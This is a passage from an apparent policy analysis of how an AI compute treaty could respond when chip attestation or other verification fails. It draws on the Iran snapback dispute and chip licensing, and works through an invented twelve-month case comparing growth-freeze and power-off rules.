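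Reagan dropped the policy just as it began to require real sacrifices, which also weakens the case that violations alone ended it. An AI standstill is likely to come under the same pressure, because idle chips lose value. The restart test should therefore depend only on whether the broken verification layer has been repaired. If a government could also demand better behavior in negotiations, as Reagan did, the freeze could continue after a complete repair or collapse before the repair was ready.

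### Snapback and the dispute over Iran

A snapback procedure restores earlier penalties automatically unless someone decides to stop it. The UN Security Council created one in July 2015 with resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and lifted UN sanctions. Under paragraph 11, a participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the relief. If it did not, the old sanctions would return (UN News, 2025).

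This reversed the effect of the veto. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under paragraph 11 the United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution needed to keep sanctions lifted. A single participant could therefore restore sanctions even if everyone else objected, which is almost the opposite of the MIRI draft's 30-day emergency limit.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but said Iran hadn't engaged seriously. Iran's foreign minister said it had made workable proposals. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for more time failed by the same count a week later,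 and the sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September.

The Europeans had to act when they did because Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, and snapback would have expired with it. The procedure took 30 days, so they had to start it by mid-September. Iran could have escaped the threat by waiting until the resolution expired. An expiry date can therefore reward one side for delaying and push the other to escalate before it needs to.

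#### Whether the sanctions are valid

The UN told member states in a note, quoted by Peoples Dispatch, that the old resolutions had been "re-applied". Russia, China and Iran rejected this. According to Iran International, China's envoy argued that the Council had never agreed that the three European countries had the authority to use snapback, and that the resolution had expired in October. Iran said the three countries had forfeited that right by failing to keep their promises under the deal.

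The Europeans seem to have the better argument on the text, because paragraph 11 required only a notification from a participant, not the Council's approval. The objection about their own conduct is more serious, since the resolution has no rule on whether a participant that has broken its promises can still complain. The United States exposed a related gap in 2020, when it tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal and most of the Council refused to recognize the attempt. An AI treaty should specify who may start an automatic procedure and whether an unresolved complaint against that party blocks it.

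A better text still wouldn't compel enforcement. Russia and China, both permanent members of the Council, trade with Iran, and sanctions they consider void have little effect on that trade. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would be the likely targets of an automatic penalty and also the governments expected to enforce it.

#### What it did to inspections

Earlier in September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed on how to resume inspections after the Israeli and American attacks in June. When sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend that agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Snapback was only one cause of the lost access, since Iran had already suspended cooperation after the attacks. But snapback didn't restore inspections, and it gave Iran another reason to keep inspectors out.

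That is a reason to worry about using automatic penalties to repair an AI verification layer. The penalties for blocking inspectors can't all be ones that lead the offender to block more of them. At least part of the pressure should end as soon as access resumes, as the registry suspension did for each country that passed.

### Chip licenses that lapse

Hardware could enforce a deadline without a vote. Each AI chip would work only with a current license, a short digital message that permits a certain amount of computation. The chip would check the license's signature, count its own operations and stop when it used up its allowance. If each license needed signatures from both the American and Chinese governments, either could stop the other's chips by refusing to sign. Finke mentions proposals for states to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure in this way but assumes states won't have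 that power.

Licenses have a useful default because chips stop unless their licenses are renewed, but the chips can keep running until the licenses expire. With 30-day licenses, a site with 100,000 H100s that had just renewed could still perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Even a one-day license would allow about eight training runs at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP. To prevent even one such run, each chip's license would have to expire after 10^19 FLOP, or about 2.8 hours of work. Computers could handle such frequent renewals, but any failure of the renewal system would quickly stop honest services too.

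Whether a license still works when the chip is the broken layer depends on the flaw:

- A stolen attestation key doesn't by itself let an owner forge licenses, because the governments sign those with different keys. But an unregistered chip could use the stolen key to pose as a registered one and collect its license.
- If an owner can install altered software, it may be able to skip the license check or reset the counter.
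- A break in the signature mathematics could let anyone write valid licenses.

In the last two cases, licenses fail exactly when the parties need them. An honest party's chips would stop on schedule, but a cheater's would keep running while appearing to have stopped. Inspectors would have to confirm the shutdown with power meters instead. Licenses are therefore better suited to failures outside the chip, such as a lost network tap or a locked door. Most existing chips would also need new hardware or a retrofit to enforce licenses.

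Governments may dislike licenses even when they work, because a rival that can stop a country's chips can also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Splitting the power to sign licenses among several neutral states would reduce that risk but would also make a quick, deliberate shutdown harder.

### Rewarding delay or punishing honest repairs

Supporters of automatic escalation argue that expiry rewards waiting. A party that benefits from the broken verification layer can attend every meeting and agree to every test, but always be late. Opponents reply that a deadline treats this party the same as an honest one with a difficult repair. If the repair needs a new chip design that takes three years, threatening the party in month six won't speed it up.

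The penalty can be set to deter stalling while limiting the expected loss to an honest party. In the earlier example, stalling is worth $2 billion a month, and an honest party has a 30 percent chance of missing a monthly milestone, compared with 80 percent for a stalling party. If the penalty applies after a single miss, it must be at least $2.5 billion to remove the gain from stalling, which would cost an honest party an expected $750 million a month. If it applies only after two misses in a row, the minimum rises to $6.25 billion, but the honest party's expected loss falls to about $280 million a month.

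Most of that improvement disappears if honest misses come in clusters. If an honest party that has missed one milestone has a 70 percent chance of missing the next because the repair is hard, its expected loss is about $660 million a month, little better than with the quick penalty. Waiting for a second miss therefore helps parties that had bad luck, but those facing hard repairs still need the technical extensions described earlier. Reagan's 1985 distinction is useful here because a late repair can still be completed and deserves time, whereas a forbidden training run can't be reversed and justifies an immediate response.

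A treaty could avoid letting the whole freeze lapse or shutting down the whole industry by treating the affected chips separately. This would weaken the objections to both expiry and escalation. The general freeze would continue past the first deadline and end on a fixed outer date, perhaps after six months, unless both governments renewed it. Unverifiable chips would have to be off by that date and stay off until they passed the restart test. Unaffected sites would reopen, as Germany's registry did while Lithuania's stayed shut, so a government could no longer hold back its rival's whole industry by delaying a repair.

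This rule would be hard on an honest country that had bought mostly flawed chips, and its rival would have an incentive to keep rejecting the repairs. If the chips restarted automatically once the repairs passed, the rival would have much less opportunity to do this. The country could also be allowed to run some of the chips before replacements arrived if it accepted substitute safeguards, such as resident inspectors and sealed network links. If neither the chips nor any substitute can be verified, keeping the chips off is still a heavy burden on a party that did nothing wrong, but switching them on would require every other party to trust that the country was staying within the treaty's limits.

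## One failure followed from first report to restart

This case is invented. Party A runs 4 million H100-equivalents and Party B runs 1 million, and both fleets grow by 5 percent a month. On day 0 a researcher reports a way to forge the attestations of every AI chip in both countries. A chip training a forbidden model can now pass as one running a chatbot. Neither government knew of the flaw. The other verification layers still work.

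Manufacturers often build on the same reference code, so one flaw could plausibly affect rival fleets. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) describes two flaws in the sample code for the Trusted Platform Module, a security component that attests to the software on ordinary computers and servers. Either flaw might let someone with privileged access to an affected machine, which its owner would normally have, forge attestations. Both AMD and Intel had affected products.

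The invented fleets are small by current standards. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Doubling both fleets would double every capacity figure in the case.

### A sample clause

Suppose the treaty contains this clause, which combines several of the options discussed in earlier sections.

| Paragraph | Text | Choice it makes |
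| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The technical body starts a standstill by publishing a preliminary finding that a verification layer is unreliable. The standstill lapses after 14 days unless the body confirms the finding. A confirmed finding stands unless both Parties reject it. | Experts start the freeze, and one government alone can't veto it |
| Scope | No Party runs more H100-equivalents than it had in service on the day of the first report. New chips go into sealed, registered storage. A Party may replace a failed chip only with the same model. | Growth stops, but existing chips keep running |
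| Checks | Inspectors may enter every declared site to count chips, read power meters and question staff. They do not rely on the layer under repair. | People and meters replace the chips' own reports |
| Repair duties | Each Party lists its affected chips within 7 days, supplies samples and design documents within 30, and opens a test site within 60. | Deadlines apply to steps a government controls, not to the fix itself |
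| Restart | A repair passes if it detects at least 177 of 181 planted violations. Growth then resumes for both Parties at once. | A test score ends the freeze without a vote |
| Deadline | The standstill ends 90 days after the first report unless both Parties renew it. | The freeze lapses by default, so either Party can refuse an extension |

If the scope paragraph used a 90-day-old register as the baseline instead, A would have to switch off about 545,000 chips and B about 136,000.

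### Twelve months under three rules

The sample clause freezes growth, and the alternatives are the power-off rule and no freeze at all. Each of the three has two versions, one in which a repair passes the test on day 60 and one in which the repair stalls and nothing passes all year.

Without a freeze, A's fleet after *t* months is 4 × 1.05^*t* million and B's is 1.05^*t* million. A party's forgone capacity is the difference between that trend and the chips it runs, added up over time. The table gives it in millions of chip-months, where one chip-month is one H100-equivalent idle for a month. Manufacturers keep delivering throughout, and the parties start running stored chips as soon as the rules allow.

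| Rule and repair | Gap, day 0 | Gap, day 30 | Gap, day 90 | Gap, month 12 | A forgoes | B forgoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No freeze, either repair | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth freeze, repaired on day 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Growth freeze, stalled, lapses on day 90 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Growth freeze, stalled, renewed all year | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 17.2 | 4.3 |
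| Power-off, repaired on day 60 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| Power-off, stalled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65.2 | 16.3 |

*Gaps are A's running chips minus B's, in millions.*

A power-off stops 5 million chips on day 0, along with every service that depends on them. Under a growth freeze, A has 200,000 new chips in storage by day 30 and B has 50,000, but AI services in both countries run as before, so the freeze would be hard for the public to notice.

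If the repair passes on day 60, then by day 90 A is running 4.63 million H100-equivalents and B 1.16 million under all three rules. The power-off, however, has idled about 21 times as much capacity as the growth freeze.

If the repair stalls, the parties have to decide on day 90 whether to renew the freeze. By then A has 630,000 chips in storage and B has 158,000. If either refuses to renew, those chips go into service even though anyone can still forge an attestation, and by month 12 the gap is the same as if there had been no freeze.

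Renewing the freeze holds the gap at 3 million running chips, but it doesn't change how many chips each party owns. At month 12, A has 7.2 million chips and B has 1.8 million, with 3.2 million of A's in storage. The gap therefore rises to 5.4 million once the freeze ends and A has installed its backlog. Installation would take some time. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that delivered chips aren't necessarily online yet. If both parties could install chips at twice their normal rate, they would clear a 90-day backlog in under three months and a twelve-month backlog in seven or eight.

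A freeze that also halted chip production would have a more lasting effect. If it lapsed on day 90 and both fleets then grew from their frozen size, the gap at month 12 would be 4.7 million.

The dollar cost can be estimated roughly from the fleets' power use. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data center has about 700,000 H100-equivalents on 1.1 gigawatts. At that ratio, the two fleets need 7.9 gigawatts. At the earlier estimate of $750 million per idle gigawatt per month, a 60-day power-off costs A about $10 billion and B $2.5 billion. A 60-day growth freeze costs A about $0.5 billion. If the repair stalls for the whole year, A loses about $77 billion under a power-off and $20 billion under a growth freeze.

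### Which party wants which rule

Under both kinds of freeze, A forgoes four chip-months for every one that B forgoes. Considering capacity alone, B gains from a freeze if stopping four of A's chips is worth more to it than running one of its own, while A gains only if stopping one of B's chips is worth more to it than running four of its own. On that basis, A will usually want no freeze and B will often want one.

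B would probably prefer a growth freeze to a power-off. Both restrain A, but a growth freeze leaves B's hospitals and companies with the AI services they already use. B's best outcome is a growth freeze that lasts all year, after which it would trail A by 2.4 million fewer chips than it otherwise would at month 12. B therefore has a reason to delay the repair, as in the earlier stalling example.

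A can accept the sample clause fairly easily if it expects a quick repair, because 0.4 million chip-months is less than 5 percent of what its fleet would supply in those two months. It will insist on the 90-day limit so that it can refuse to renew the freeze if the repair stalls. B will want the freeze to continue until the repair passes, so the deadline paragraph is likely to be the hardest part of the clause to negotiate.

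The 90-day limit also weakens B's motive to stall. If B delays the repair from day 60 to day 90, A forgoes another half a million chip-months. After day 90, delay gains B nothing unless A agrees to renew.

The compromise suggested in the previous section works badly here. It would end the general freeze on a fixed date but require unverifiable chips to be off by then. Every chip is unverifiable in this case, so if the date were day 90 and the repair stalled, A would lose 53 million chip-months over the year instead of 0.9 million. The compromise makes sense when only a minority of chips are flawed, or when resident inspectors can vouch for most of the rest.

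### If B hides 10,000 chips

Ten thousand hidden chips amount to only 1 percent of B's fleet and 0.3 percent of the gap, so they barely affect the capacity figures. But B could use them for work that the declared chips are not allowed to do. By the earlier calculation, they could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 60 days and 3 × 10^26 in a year. The yearly total is about 60 percent of the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates xAI used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model.

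The hidden site can do this work under any of the three rules, because it was never declared, but the rules differ in what A can do in the meantime. Under a power-off, B's hidden chips are the only large cluster running in either country, and A has no AI of its own to help it search for them or respond. A growth freeze exposes A much less, because A's existing fleet keeps running. If A suspects a hidden site, it should be more reluctant to accept a power-off and spend more on finding the site.

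How easily B could hide the site depends on which chips it used. At the data center described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents need 170 megawatts for computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. At that ratio, 10,000 would cost $790 million and need about 21 megawatts, well above the 10-megawatt level at which satellite software found every site in the test described earlier. The same capacity in Nvidia's newer servers would need only about 7 megawatts, so a site using smuggled American chips would be easier to hide.

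A also couldn't be sure that B had hidden only 10,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling went undetected. The smuggling violated American export controls, but a government joining a treaty could declare the chips. The estimate shows that large numbers of chips can escape one country's controls. It is weaker evidence that a state could hide them from treaty inspectors.

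### If attestation was the only check

The growth freeze is the least burdensome restriction in this case, but it does almost nothing about forged attestations. B's existing million chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft allows, in about 17 minutes. The other verification layers may detect the run if they work, but nobody would detect it if attestation was the only check on how chips were used.

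The earlier decision rule quantifies the difference. Suppose that the chance someone is exploiting the flaw is 5 percent, and that a month of undetected cheating would do $300 billion of harm. With no other check, the expected harm is $15 billion a month. Powering off both fleets costs about $6 billion a month, so it is worthwhile if it stops the cheating.

If five other layers remained and each independently missed half of all violations, about 3 percent would go unnoticed and the expected harm would fall to roughly $0.5 billion. A power-off would then cost about twelve times as much as the harm it prevented, so the parties would do better with no freeze while engineers repair the chips. A might still agree to a growth freeze to reassure B, but mainly for political reasons.

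With these figures, a power-off is worthwhile if the remaining layers would together miss more than about 39 percent of violations. Two remaining layers that each miss half are enough to avoid a power-off, but one isn't. The remaining layers could easily miss more than 39 percent in a treaty's first years, while the technical layers are still immature.

The parties could switch the chips back on sooner, before they are fixed, by adding a new check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work alongside data center staff, question them and examine the hardware. It argues that this would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. That seems optimistic for a run that takes 17 minutes, but catching even two-thirds of violations would be enough, on these figures, to justify switching the chips back on.

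When the failed check was the only one, the parties' preferences also move closer together. Each now has to fear that the other will produce a forbidden model, so A may accept a short power-off it would otherwise have resisted. A would still want a faster repair than B does if it believes B is honoring the shutdown.

### Assumptions behind these results

Two months is probably optimistic for the repair. The CERT Coordination Center says it notified AMD, Intel and other companies of the forged-attestation flaws on 20 April 2026 and published the flaws 113 days later, on 11 August, when fixes were available. Customers still had to install the updates after that. If the private notice counted as the first report, the sample clause would have lapsed 23 days before publication. A power-off lasting 113 days would cost A nearly twice as much as one lasting 60.

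A repair may also stall without anyone acting in bad faith. If software couldn't fix the chips, Scher and colleagues think engineers might retrofit secure monitoring in one to two years, provided the parties were already tracking the chips. The figures for month 12 would then reflect an ordinary hardware problem.

The case assumes that the flaw affects both fleets equally. If only B's chips were flawed, a power-off would stop B's million chips while A's fleet kept growing, and the gap would reach 7.2 million by month 12. A would then have a reason to want a power-off, and B would resist it. Governments negotiating a treaty can't know whose chips will fail first, which should make each more willing to accept a moderate rule.

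Growth of 5 percent a month multiplies a fleet by 1.8 in a year. Epoch AI found that computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, or about 8 percent a month. At that rate, the gap without a freeze would reach 7.8 million. But a treaty might slow growth even when verification works, because the MIRI draft lets its Executive Council limit annual chip production.

H100-equivalents also leave out some of what chips can do. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year, because memory and the connections between chips matter as well as raw speed. The sample clause therefore lets a party replace a failed chip only with the same model. Otherwise, a party could swap in chips with better memory and increase its useful capacity without raising its H100-equivalent count.

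Equal growth is a more doubtful assumption if A stands for the United States and B for China. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of seven to one instead of four to one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 without access to foreign memory. If B's fleet grew by only 2 percent a month, the gap without a freeze would reach 5.9 million in a year.

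B's gain from a growth freeze depends on the choice of measure more than any other result does. If both fleets grow at the same rate, A has four times as many chips as B whenever both fleets are running, with or without a freeze. B gains from holding the gap at 3 million chips if A's advantage depends on the number of extra chips, but only loses capacity if it depends on the ratio. If B grew at 2 percent a month, the ratio would rise to almost six to one without a freeze, so B would benefit from a freeze on either measure.
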